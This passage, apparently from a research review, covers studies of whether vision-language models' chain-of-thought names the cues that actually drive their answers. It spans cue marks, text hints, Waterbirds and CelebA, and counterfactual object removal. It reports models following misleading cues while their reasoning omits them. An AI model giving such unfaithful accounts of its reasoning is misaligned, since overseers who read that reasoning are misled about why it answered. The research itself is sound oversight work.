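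In some cases, the model's reasoning correctly supported one object, but the model then abruptly chose the other. These reversals happened more often when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so an inspector could use them as a warning sign even when the reasoning doesn't mention the cue. They were less common with visual cues, though.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also used Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, the twelve models named the surroundings as a reason in 41% to 94% of cases. On CelebA, none named gender as a reason in more than 1% of cases, although many mentioned it in passing. The researchers suggest that models name cues that seem reasonable to use, which would include water as a clue to a water bird but not gender as a reason for calling hair blond.

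A second explanation is that gender may have had little effect on the answers. The accuracy gap ranged from 7 to 64 points on Waterbirds but was at most 10 on CelebA, where one model did slightly better when gender pointed to the wrong answer. The CelebA photographs have no matched versions, so nobody knows which answers gender changed. If it changed few answers, leaving it out of the reasoning would usually be correct. The models' failure to mention thicker boxes is better evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because in that test the researchers counted only answers that the cue had changed.

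None of these cues came from training on deliberately biased data, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. A counterpart to the hospital-tag experiment would train a vision-language model on tagged X-rays, add and remove the tag to confirm that the model relies on it, and only then ask the model to explain its answers.

### Naming a cue and following it anyway

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) found cases where a model that names a cue is no safer than one that doesn't. They asked four open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, for the colour of a polygon and added marks to the picture indicating a wrong option. In some conditions, they also added a text hint for the same wrong option. They scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly without cues.

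| Qwen2.5-VL, 50 questions | Marks only | Marks and text hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer | 44 | 49 |
| Did so without naming any cue | 40 | 6 |

Silent errors almost disappeared, but errors overall became more common. In the 49 errors with both cues, the model named only the text hint in 35 and named the marks in only 8. If someone had removed the hint after reading the reasoning, the marks alone would still have misled the model in most cases. Asking for visual evidence and an acknowledgement of cues also reduced silent errors, from 6 to 0 on 40 matched questions, but the number of wrong answers stayed at 39.

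The pattern varied. Qwen3.5, a newer model, followed the marks on only 8 of 48 questions without the hint and 24 with it. On photographs with recoloured objects, adding the hint increased both total and silent errors in all four models. Because the hint and the marks also differ in how conspicuous they are, the results do not prove that models generally report text more faithfully than pictures.

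Sometimes the image contributes little to the answer. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that hiding up to 75% of the visual evidence lowered accuracy only marginally. The models were often answering from patterns in the question. In those cases, an explanation based on the image would be unfaithful even if it described the image accurately.

### Removing an object and reading the explanation

Hints and marks are unusual additions to a picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead removes one ordinary object, such as a backpack, with an image editor. The researchers compare the answer probabilities before and after, p and q, and check whether either explanation mentions the object:

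shift = ½ · Σ |p − q|

If the probabilities of four answers change from 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the shift is ½ (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.4. The score is the correlation, over thousands of picture pairs, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the object. Listing everything in view does not raise a model's score, because the model then mentions important and unimportant objects alike.

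A simpler score counts a failure only when removing the object changes the top answer and the explanation doesn't mention the object. This score is often close to its maximum simply because few answers change. If removing the object changes 5 answers in 100 and the model never mentions it, the score is still 95%.

To check whether the editor was causing the shifts, the researchers had it redraw pictures without removing anything, which had a smaller effect than removing an object. In a manual check of 141 pairs, 88% had a correct edit and description. Across eight open models, the reasoning sometimes left out an object whose removal changed the probabilities a lot and mentioned one whose removal changed them little. Explanations the models wrote after answering matched the shifts more closely than reasoning they wrote beforehand.
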